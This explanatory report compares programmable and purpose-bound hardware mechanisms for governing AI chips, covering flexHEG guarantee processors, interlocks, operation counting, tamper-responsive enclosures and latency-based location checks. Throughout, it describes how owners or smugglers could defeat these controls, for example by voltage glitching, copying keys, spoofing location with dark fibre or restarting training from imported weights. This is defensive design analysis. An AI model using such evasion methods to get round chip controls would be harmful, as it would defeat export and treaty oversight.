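# Programmable platforms and purpose-bound mechanisms for governing AI chips

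## What separates a programmable chip governance platform from a purpose-bound mechanism?

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function, built into an AI chip or attached to it, that proves what the chip does or restricts what it can do. Such mechanisms attract interest because training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, a handful of companies dominate the supply, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy data or an algorithm. Governments could therefore use chips as a point of control, for instance to enforce export restrictions or to check that a rival keeps to a treaty. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for changes to the design of AI hardware, and treats control over the movement of chips as a separate approach.

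Two imaginary chips show the main division among the proposals. The first can only show roughly where it is. It holds a secret key and a circuit that signs a reply whenever a server at a known place sends it a message. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the reply arrives limits how far the chip can be from the server, and a regulator can use that limit to check that an exported chip has not gone to a forbidden country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes checks of this kind.

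The other chip sits beside a small auxiliary processor that runs governance rules as software. The rules might require a location check this year. Next year, the parties who hold the right keys could sign new rules that cap the computation in a single training run, and the same hardware would apply them without anyone opening the server.

The location-only chip has a purpose-bound mechanism, which is designed to do one job and is hard to adapt to another. The chip with replaceable rules is a programmable platform, a secure base on a chip or server that can run different governance rules. Authorised parties can replace these rules after sale. The rules the platform enforces at a given time are its rule set.

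### The hardware and the cryptography

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the enormous amount of simple arithmetic that AI models require. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point in this literature, has 80 billion transistors, and a frontier developer may run more than 100,000 H100s. Firmware is the low-level code that operates a device's components, underneath the operating system and any program a user installs.

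Signing keys come in pairs: a private key, which its holder keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures but not to forge them. When a manufacturer signs a firmware update, every chip it has sold can use a public key stored on the device to confirm that the update is genuine. Secure boot requires this check at start-up, so firmware without a valid signature does not run. The H100 has this feature, according to an Nvidia product brief quoted in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*.

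A signature check alone would accept an old firmware version with a known flaw, since the manufacturer signed that too. Devices therefore add rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and sets the lowest version the chip will load. Neither defence is foolproof. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply at the exact moment of the signature check so that unauthorised firmware passes.

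Attestation uses the same cryptography in the other direction. The device gathers facts about its identity, software or activity, signs them with its private key, and sends the signed statement to someone who can check it against a register of public keys. This works only if the device's key stays secret. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who could read the key could load it onto a second chip elsewhere and have that chip answer the location checks. Attestation also fails if someone corrupts the data before the device signs it, because the device then puts a genuine signature on a false statement.

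Much of this is ordinary technology. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), includes among its examples on-chip mechanisms that keep unauthorised applications off iPhones and others that let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The likely attacker is different in AI governance, because the chip's owner may have the most to gain from defeating the mechanism and can physically tamper with the chip.

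Like a seal, a tamper-evident casing shows an inspector that someone has broken in, but it does not stop the intruder. A tamper-responsive casing has sensors that detect a breach and trigger a reaction, such as wiping the secret keys or permanently disabling the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying how an owner has used a set of chips. Guarantees about future use need a tamper response, because an owner who no longer minds being caught could otherwise break open the casing and keep using the chips.

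### Four properties behind the word "flexible"

Advocates of programmable platforms call them flexible, a word that covers four separate properties: what the mechanism can observe, what it can compute, what it can block, and who can change it. Petrie and Aarne include a separate design requirement for each: access to data about the accelerator's workload, the ability to run general-purpose logic, control over the accelerator's use, and a secure update process. A device can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

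A device's location largely determines what it can observe. A processor in the network controller can read the data that passes between servers. One in a server's management module can read power consumption, but it is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. The computation a device needs depends on how much judgement the rule requires. Comparing a count of operations with a limit takes very little logic, but working out from a training run's records whether a developer used a particular training method takes a general-purpose processor.

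Blocking can be separated from both. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the machine's operator cannot read or alter a running program. Software in this environment can keep a detailed and credible record of how a developer trained a model, but it cannot stop the developer from running other software without a record. An off-switch can halt a chip without any information about the work the chip was doing.

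The last property is the update authority, the party or parties whose signatures a device requires before it accepts new rules. Some designs have none, and in others it is the manufacturer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of options, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Some disagreements about flexibility are probably about only one of these properties. For example, a government might tolerate a device that observes a great deal and can run any check, provided that the device cannot stop the chip.

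### Five designs, from fixed to programmable

Five designs from the literature can be placed on a rough scale.

| Design | Observes | Computes | Blocks | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuitry | Its own count of operations | A licence check | The chip's essential logic | Nobody |
| Fixed logic with adjustable settings | Nothing; it needs an outside trigger | Nothing beyond applying the setting | Speed, by degrees | The holder of the trigger, but only the setting |
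| Single-purpose function in updatable firmware | Clock cycles | A licence check | The whole chip | The manufacturer |
| Programmable base that proves claims | Workload data | General-purpose checks | Nothing | The update authority, if the owner installs the update |
| Programmable base that enforces rules | Workload data | General-purpose checks | Whatever the rule set forbids | The update authority, if necessary by forced update |

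*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the clearest case of fixed circuitry. It proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs to function. Each block has a usage allowance and halts the logic it controls when the allowance is zero, as it is when the chip powers on. To refill the allowance, the block generates a random number, the owner sends it to an authorising body, and the body returns a signed licence valid only for that number. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The public key used to check the licences is built into the circuit, so the authorising body cannot be changed after the chip is manufactured.

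Adjustable settings make a purpose-bound mechanism slightly more flexible. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) presents four hardware controls that slow AI work by restricting a GPU's memory system, and tests them in a simulation of Nvidia's A100. Cutting the capacity of the L2 cache, a shared on-chip memory, to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent while a model was processing its prompt, but made almost no difference while it was generating its answer. Lengthening the cache's delay eightfold produced the reverse pattern, with an 80 per cent drop during generation. An authority could therefore choose how much to slow a chip and, to some extent, which kind of work to slow, but it could not use these circuits to check a chip's location or count the operations in a training run.

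Petrie's earlier, firmware-based design is harder to classify. Its only function is offline licensing. The chip stops unless it has an unused operating licence, which is a signed, expiring permission for that specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, 10^15 in his example. But the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer could therefore replace the key, the cycle meter or the entire function with another signed update, and one of Petrie's aims for the design is to make it easy to move to finer-grained controls later. The mechanism is purpose-bound in what it does today, but only the manufacturer's restraint or the law keeps it that way.

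The two programmable designs are both versions of flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, the best-developed proposal for a programmable platform. It combines a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and checks that the rules are followed, with a secure enclosure around both. A device set up only to prove claims might certify that a developer trained a model with less than a stated amount of computation, without disclosing the exact figure. Petrie and Aarne reason that updates can then be voluntary, because each attestation identifies the guarantees behind it. An owner who skips an update merely cannot prove compliance with the newer rules. Petrie and colleagues argue that such a device gives states no new coercive power. A government could still legally require owners to produce the attestations, but the chip itself would not enforce that requirement.

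An enforcing platform blocks work that breaks the rule set. Its updates have to be forced, because an owner could decline a voluntary update that made the rules stricter. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a device that must install new firmware every three months or stop working. Whether an update alone could later turn a platform sold for verification into an enforcing one depends on its hardware, particularly on whether the guarantee processor can halt the accelerator.

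Rigid hardware does not guarantee a fixed policy, either. The embedded off-switch only checks a signature, and Petrie leaves open how the authorising body should make its decisions, so that body could grant or withhold licences on any ground. For firmware-based licensing, Petrie and Aarne sketch a scheme in which renewing a licence depends on auditors having seen evidence of compliant use. The conditions for renewal could then change every month without any update to the chip.

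A narrow function does not guarantee strong security. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared three ways to meter computation on a chip: embedded off-switches, the guarantee processor, and the performance counters that engineers already use for debugging. He judged that the counters were the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined adversary, because firmware interfaces give access to them. He also judged that on-chip metering as a whole still needs research and development.

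### Where the proposals came from

In January 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined hardware mechanisms for chips under US export controls and proposed licensing as a tool of AI governance. A CNAS report from the same month came closer to proposing a general-purpose platform, describing on-chip mechanisms as "a platform for adaptive governance". In its example architecture, every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module that blocked the chip unless its firmware and any required operating licence were valid and up to date.

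The flexHEG proposal followed in August 2024, first as a short memo. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) sets two requirements that it says distinguish flexHEG from other compute governance proposals: the check must have no technically viable bypass that doesn't leave the device permanently inoperable, and the mechanism must offer "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware". The rules it lists for a single device include caps on training computation, limits on data set size and compulsory evaluations during large training runs. In an interim report dated 23 August, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) argued that the mechanism should be programmable because it is hard to predict which rules a developing technology will need. Purpose-bound thinking persisted. In December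 2024, CNAS (2024) defined hardware-enabled mechanisms by the "specific security and governance objectives" they serve, a wording that fits either approach.

The fullest statement of the flexHEG idea is a three-part report dated April 2025, which the British research funder ARIA commissioned. The first part gives an overview, the second covers the engineering, and the third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers relations between states. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the idea, had imagined a device that would enforce a multilaterally agreed rule set entirely by itself, report to no authority, and have built-in limits on what future rule sets could contain. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key aspects of this were probably infeasible, technically and politically,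 at least in early versions. They widened the definition to include devices that only verify. An objection to enforced rules may therefore not apply to a flexHEG configured only to verify.

### The points of comparison

The choice between programmable and purpose-bound designs depends largely on three considerations. Adaptability is how easily a mechanism can follow changes in AI technology or policy once the chips are in use. Mission creep, also called function creep, is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Acceptability is whether the inspected party, meaning the state, company or chip owner whose conduct the mechanism checks or restricts, would accept the device in its own data centre.

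## How would a programmable platform work inside an AI server?

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor sits between an AI chip and everything the chip communicates with. Its location in the server largely determines how much it can check.

Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 Blackwell accelerators. Each tray carries four accelerators, two ordinary processors (CPUs) that manage them, and four network interface controllers (NICs) that connect the tray to other racks. An accelerator keeps the model and its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the chip. It exchanges data with other accelerators in its rack over NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect, and with other racks through the NICs. Connections further from the chip carry less data per second. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second to memory, 900 over NVLink, and 128 over the connection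 that leads to the wider network. A checking device near the edge of the server therefore has much less traffic to process, but it misses data that stays closer to the chip.

### A processor, a casing and a place on the data path

The guarantee processor can be much smaller and slower than the accelerator, which is a good reason to keep the two separate. Its maker could publish the entire design without revealing trade secrets, and a suspicious government could have its own engineers inspect it. The processor still needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and hardware for encryption and signatures. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to recompute samples of the accelerator's results, so they want it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 identical compute units on a Blackwell chip, about half a per cent of the total.

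A published design does not prove that the manufactured chips follow it. Inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design. A server could also use guarantee processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all three and accept the majority result, so that a hidden flaw in one is not enough to falsify a check.

The secure enclosure has to keep attackers out while letting heat escape, up to 1,200 watts from a single B200 chip. In one common approach, a mesh of fine conductors runs through the walls, and sensors detect the change in its electrical properties when someone cuts it. The system might respond by discharging capacitors into the chip to burn it out, or by triggering antifuses, tiny one-time switches inside the chip that permanently change its wiring. Capacitors could be added to existing accelerators, but antifuses have to be part of the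 chip's design.

If nobody may open the casing, a routine fault inside it can mean a lost accelerator. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. A casing around a whole rack is quicker to design than one fitted to a particular chip, but it contains more parts that can fail, and a single breach exposes every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare accelerators so the unit can keep working after a few failures.

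The interlock, Petrie and Aarne's term for a flexHEG component that sits directly on the main data path, makes the measurements hard to fake. If all data and instructions must pass through it, the guarantee processor can read and block them without relying on the accelerator's own reports of its activity. The accelerator can remain a black box, which makes it easier to adapt the design to a new or foreign chip.

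The interlock must be fast enough to keep up with the traffic. Ideally, it would also encrypt data leaving the enclosure so that nobody can read or alter it on its way to another device. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption with an authenticity check takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting an H100's traffic this way would take the equivalent of about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power for the wider network, about 3 per cent for NVLink, and about 11 per cent for memory.

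*flexHEG*, a talk by Dalrymple (2025), who originated the idea, describes a more demanding version. Its enclosure also generates ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to mask signals that might leak from the chip, and its rules could change as often as every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. Dalrymple considers software without exploitable bugs achievable, citing work by the American defence research agency DARPA between 2013 and 2017. He is less certain about protection against physical and electromagnetic attack.

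### What the processor can measure

| Measurement | What it shows | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's structure and state, with snapshots for later audits | Depends on the route: a sophisticated owner may be able to fake readings that pass through several other components |
| Instructions | The operations the chip received | Only as far as the chip executes what it receives |
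| Network traffic | How accelerators share a workload, and which ones form a cluster | Well, if every exit passes through the interlock |
| Performance counters | Operations performed, memory access, use of the interconnect | Only as far as the accelerator and its firmware report correctly |
| Power use | The type of workload, and unusual patterns | Hard to fake without physical changes, but the evidence is indirect |

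A difficult rule needs more than one source of evidence. A power reading can suggest that a chip is training a model rather than answering users' questions, but it gives little information about which model. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining independent sources, because someone trying to cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently.

They also propose random recomputation. Suppose the accelerator's owner declares that the chip multiplied two large tables of numbers. The guarantee processor picks a small random sample of entries in the answer, recomputes them and compares the results. If one entry in a hundred were wrong, 300 independent random checks would find at least one error about 95 per cent of the time. A small processor can therefore check a large one if it has access to the true inputs and outputs.

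This shows that the chip did the declared work, but not that it did nothing else. Petrie and colleagues describe compute accounting as a way to rule out undeclared work. The owner produces verified records of every workload and of any idle time, and shows that together they account for the data centre's full capacity.

### Four routes into the server

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator's chip or circuit board gives it the best access to data. If it is on the chip, its signals never cross an exposed wire, and a smuggler could not easily divert accelerators before the governance hardware is installed. This route is also the slowest, and it requires the manufacturer's cooperation throughout. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier development.

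A retrofit adds a separately made component to an existing server. The component could occupy a spare expansion slot or replace an existing part. This approach depends less on the accelerator's designer and could cover chips that a country already owns. However, an attacker may find it easier to disconnect an added part than one inside the chip, so the enclosure has to provide more of the protection against tampering.

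Firmware changes need no new parts. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU for management and security tasks, and one of them, the GPU System Processor, reportedly has full access to the rest of the chip. New firmware might turn such a component into a guarantee processor. But outsiders cannot easily audit a proprietary chip, and secure boot requires code signed by the component's manufacturer.

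Software is the quickest route. The checking program runs in a trusted execution environment on the CPU that manages the accelerators, and the environment signs a record of the code and data loaded. In April 2025 Nvidia's version was an early-access product for a single server node. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI across CPUs and GPUs, lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB100/200 among the accelerators with this protection. This approach can document compliant work but cannot block other work. Petrie and Aarne also doubt that it would withstand a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access, a problem that affects existing secure hardware more widely.

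The faster routes are thus generally the less secure ones, but the routes need not be exclusive. Programs that check a training run in software could later move to a dedicated guarantee processor if it has access to the same information, and Petrie and Aarne see the software route as a good place to develop these programs.

### Why the network interface controller is the favoured part

Petrie and Aarne prefer to start with a retrofit that adapts or replaces the network interface controller (NIC). A large training run has to exchange data between servers, and that data already passes through the NIC. Modern NICs handle up to 800 gigabits per second, encrypt traffic as it passes, contain programmable processors, and can read an accelerator's memory directly. The same NIC could serve different makes of accelerator, whereas a design inside the chip would need new work for each.

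Amazon's Nitro system is a commercial precedent. It uses network cards as a security boundary between customers who share Amazon's machines, and Amazon fits its own network cards to its NVL72 systems. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it is not on the data path, as the network card is. Memory chips with built-in processors would have better access to the workload, but memory makers were still trying to develop them in 2025.

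An interlock at the NIC would read traffic between racks, but not the data that the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 exchange over NVLink, which doesn't pass through a NIC. To monitor activity within a rack, it would need memory readings or a second interlock elsewhere. It might have to treat the rack as a single unit. Data centre operators would also have to consent to deployment. Many have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which Petrie and Aarne think could be replaced, but at a cost.

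### Counting the operations in a training run

The most detailed example of a flexHEG rule is a count of the operations used to create a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The total used in training is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, and European and American regulators have written such totals into their rules.

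Ordinary bookkeeping is easy to cheat because it relies on the developer's own description of its work. A developer could report that 80 per cent of a data centre serves users and 20 per cent trains models when the whole site is working on one training run. It could also describe the stages of one long run as several unrelated projects. Petrie and Aarne's scheme instead counts every operation that could have contributed to a piece of data, whatever the developer calls the work.

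It assumes that each interlock can count the operations on its own accelerator, and then proceeds as follows:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, so that no earlier results remain in memory.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every session known to have contributed and the count for each.
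4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs contain the same session, it keeps the larger count.

When an interlock holding log *L* receives log *M*, it sets its entry for each session *s* to max(*L*(*s*), *M*(*s*)). The total count behind the interlock's data is the sum of all the entries. Taking the maximum is safe because each session's count only rises, so the larger number already includes the smaller one.

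The log needs a separate entry for each accelerator because a single running total would count some operations twice. For example, accelerator A might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a running total, B's result would arrive labelled 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to reach 5,000. With separate entries, the returned log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A has already counted its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and reaches the correct total of 3,000.

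An identifier takes 16 bytes and a count takes 12, so a cluster with a million sources needs a log of about 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, but a 100-gigabyte-per-second controller needs 0.3 milliseconds to send it, which would slow down small, frequent messages. In those cases, intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of accelerators.

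A complete record of every operation would grow too large for any single device to hold. Petrie and Aarne suppose that each accelerator runs ten kernels per second (a kernel is a small program that performs one step of the work) and that describing each takes a kilobyte, which makes 10 kilobytes per second per accelerator. If 100,000 accelerators contribute to one workload, the record would grow by 1 gigabyte every second, or roughly 2.6 million gigabytes in a month. The running count avoids this problem because its size depends on the number of sources and not on how long they run.

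The log is sent before the data, so during a long transfer the accelerator may perform further operations that affect the data still to come. The interlock can therefore declare a somewhat higher count in advance and halt the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. These small overstatements do not accumulate across messages because the receiver keeps a maximum for each source.

Data from outside is the larger loophole. A developer could train a model elsewhere, bring in the half-finished result as "training data", and start again from a low count. The interlock can record a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) of everything that enters. An auditor could later confirm that they had inspected the data with that fingerprint and found that people produced it. The interlock could let small unexplained inputs through if the log tracks their total size.

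Alternatively, the system could impose a delay by accepting only data whose fingerprint an auditor or a public blockchain recorded at least a set time earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations by restarting from saved results. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder separate clusters that secretly work in parallel, because they would have to exchange results constantly.

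The scheme depends on the local count, which comes from performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or an estimate from power use. The scheme adds these counts exactly, but the total is only as reliable as the measurements. The total may also miss work that never reaches another accelerator, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning examples. These problems seem manageable if the limit has a generous margin, but they would matter more if a developer's legal position depended on a difference of a few per cent.

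### A second rule on the same hardware

If the parties later decide that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations may run only on approved devices, the platform will already have much of what it needs to enforce that rule. Each flexHEG has its own key pair, the interlock can encrypt outgoing data, and the operation log shows whether the rule applies to a model.

Petrie and Aarne describe how such devices form an encrypted cluster. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor then obtains the public keys of its intended recipients, either from a local list or from an outside authority that also approves the connection. The processor generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved recipient, and uses the session key to encrypt everything it sends. A device outside the group may receive the data but cannot read it.

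The new rule set would apply the same method to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model. The weights could leave an enclosure only if they were encrypted for devices on the approved list. Those devices would need to run a matching rule, or the first recipient could pass the weights on unprotected. The model's answers to users must leave in readable form, so the rule would also have to limit the size of unencrypted output to prevent someone from sending out the weights disguised as answers.

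Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. They see it as a way to let a foreign customer use a model privately without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. The access could also be irrevocable. Dalrymple contrasts this with ordinary online access, where the supplier keeps some leverage because it can cut the customer off.

An update could add these rules only if the original hardware was capable of enforcing them. A device that only measures power could help count operations, but it couldn't control what leaves the server. The second rule requires an interlock on every data path out of the server, with enough capacity to encrypt the traffic.

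Preventing model theft requires stronger physical protection than enforcing an operation limit. A state might have to tamper with thousands of accelerators to evade an operation limit, which would give inspectors a fair chance of noticing, but it needs to break open only one to steal a model. Hardware that is secure enough for an operation limit may therefore be inadequate for preventing theft, even though it can run the software for both.

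Other rules are further from being enforceable. To enforce a limit on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour, the guarantee processor would have to recognise the method from the operations performed. The simplest solution is to keep detailed logs and memory snapshots for human auditors, but this exposes the developer's secrets. A classifier could check for typical patterns, but a developer could disguise a forbidden workload until it passed. Petrie and Aarne are most hopeful about having developers declare each operation as it happens, while the processor checks samples of the declarations and analyses the resulting record. They describe this as a research project and estimate that the description language and checking system alone would take about 20 person-years.

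### What an update cannot add

New software can make better use of existing measurements, but it cannot add a missing sensor. For example, if the guarantee processor has no connection to the accelerator's memory, no later rule set will let it inspect the model there. The hardware also fixes the processing speed, the encryption capacity and the position of the interlock. The hardware design therefore determines the range of what a platform can do, and advocates who call it general-purpose are referring to the logic it can run.

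Even perfect sensors could not detect a user's intent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches for security flaws in a computer program. The calculations are the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. A rule can separate permitted from forbidden uses only if their computations differ, and many definitions of misuse depend on what happens afterwards. A guarantee processor also cannot certify that a model is "safe" if nobody can define the term precisely enough to test it.

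The platform also cannot detect computation on other machines. A developer allowed to export unencrypted weights can continue training them on ordinary chips or combine them with other models. Petrie and colleagues think this would add no more capability than a tenfold increase in computation, and suggest setting limits conservatively to allow for it. A government that wanted to keep models below the equivalent of 10^26 operations might therefore have to set the limit for exported weights at 10^25.

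Developers can also hide the size of some systems from devices that do cover them. A developer could train several specialist models separately and send each user's question to the right one. Because the models would exchange little or no data, each would have its own modest operation count, and no guarantee processor could detect that it was handling part of a larger system. Regulators could ask developers to report their training runs and look for suspicious groups of similar ones, but this would rely on ordinary oversight rather than on the devices.

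### What exists in late 2026

Commercial products already provide part of what a programmable platform needs. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that CPUs, GPUs and network chips can attest that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Confidential computing can also verify which code is running in a protected area. Companies built these features mainly to protect customers' data, so an owner who doesn't want to use them may be able to avoid doing so.

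Prototypes of flexHEG components have appeared since 2024. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was not meant to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a later prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* presents an open-source demonstration of something like the second rule, in which one party uses another's model under agreed terms inside a secure area. The demonstration runs on Intel CPUs, and the institute says it needs better performance and protection against certain hardware attacks before deployment.

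Work on the enclosure is at a similar stage. A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a method of destroying a GPU in response to tampering, developed and tested with commercially available products. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product stops even nanometre-scale modifications to a chip, but an advertisement is weak evidence of performance.

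Funding for this work has been modest by the standards of the chip industry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2024), in *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, recommended $4.1 million in grants. These included $1.23 million for the engineering firm Amodo Design, a total of $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil, and $461,000 for TamperSec. Most of the rest was for universities. Longview Philanthropy offered another $2 million to $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which was open until June 2025. It invited both flexible and narrowly tailored designs, and noted that the narrow ones might be technically easier.

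Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious outside effort to build a complete system would cost $10 million to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a three-year programme of about $30 million that would produce a mature prototype working in a relevant environment and leave industry to turn it into a product. No published project appears to have combined a guarantee processor, an interlock and a tamper-responsive enclosure on a frontier accelerator. Ansari's 2026 survey cites a description of hardware-based remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven". That description is still fair for the system as a whole, though too harsh for some of its parts.

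The closest thing to a working NIC interlock is a prototype that only limits how fast a tray of accelerators can communicate. Amodo built it in 2026 using programmable network cards, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Training a large model across many servers requires much more communication than running one, and MIRI found in its own experiments on accelerators that such limits do separate the two. Although the cards are programmable, the rule they enforce is very simple and doesn't require analysing the workload.

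Other researchers want to move the checking out of the server. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording hashes of all the information that enters and leaves a data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a related arrangement in which taps on the network cables capture evidence and inspectors evaluate random samples of it on isolated machines. Because the analysis happens elsewhere, the rules could change without an update to any chip. Rival parties would not need to agree on a processor they all trust, which is probably flexHEG's hardest requirement. But taps that only record traffic cannot stop a forbidden training run while it is under way.

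## How do purpose-bound mechanisms work, and how narrow are they?

Purpose-bound mechanisms are closer to everyday use than programmable platforms. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets a customer prove which chips it has and where they are. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Operating licences and the "fixed set", which limits how many chips can work closely together, still exist mainly as designs. Each of these mechanisms does a simple job but can still give somebody a great deal of control over the chip's owner.

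### Measuring distance with a signal

In a location check, a trusted server at a known place, called the landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can replay an old reply.

The elapsed time limits the distance. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes *T* milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most half of that on the outward journey, so the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies:

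*d* ≤ 200 × *T* / 2 = 100 × *T*

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is probably much shorter, because the chip's calculation and the network equipment take up some of that time. The landmark doesn't need to subtract these delays, since including them only makes the distance limit larger.

Radio signals travel faster through air than light does through fibre, covering nearly 300 km per millisecond. A smuggler with a chain of microwave links could therefore reply within 10 milliseconds from almost 1,500 km away. A regulator who expects a well-funded opponent should use this larger distance.

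The check can only establish a maximum distance between the chip and a landmark. As Erich Grunewald, a researcher on export controls, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A busy network or an indirect cable route can make a nearby chip look distant, but a distant chip can look nearby only if someone has copied its key or tampered with a landmark. An owner who deliberately delays the replies therefore cannot fake compliance and only fails to prove it. The check is useful only if the regulator treats missing proof as a reason to investigate.

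The check has to be more demanding when the prohibited destination is nearby. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip there could not answer a Singapore landmark in less than 17 milliseconds, and a reply in 5 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to show that the chip had not crossed it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore recommends dense networks of landmarks near the places where diversion is most likely.

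With several landmarks, each measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this method on a rented cloud machine. The circles ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world and included the real one. They were larger than necessary because networks give test messages low priority and may route them indirectly. One of the 169 measuring stations that responded reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, evidently because the register was wrong. The method discards such outliers. O'Gara and colleagues describe a protocol that also tolerates a certain share of compromised landmarks.

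Some systems estimate a chip's position from typical internet delays instead of using the speed of light to calculate a strict limit on how far away it could be. This is more precise but easier to fool. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could make a chip appear to be somewhere else by using dark fibre (cable that is installed but not in ordinary use) to make the delay shorter than the system expects.

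The check has some limits that better timing would not remove. A chip must be powered and connected to reply, so the check gives no information while the chip is in a crate or a warehouse. It also does not show who is using the chip, so a company in Malaysia could keep every GPU where it promised and rent them all to a customer in China.

A well-designed location check, however, discloses very little. Petrie and colleagues describe a version where the device contacts the landmark without identifying itself, works out its location, and certifies only that it is in a permitted area. A device could also delay its replies so that they only just confirm it is in the right region. The hardware only has to prove its identity, so it does not need a full flexHEG, although a secure enclosure would make the identity key harder to steal.

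### What the CSET study found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest assessment of these methods. It compares five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning and estimates based on signal delay or the networks a chip connects to. The study judges each method on whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

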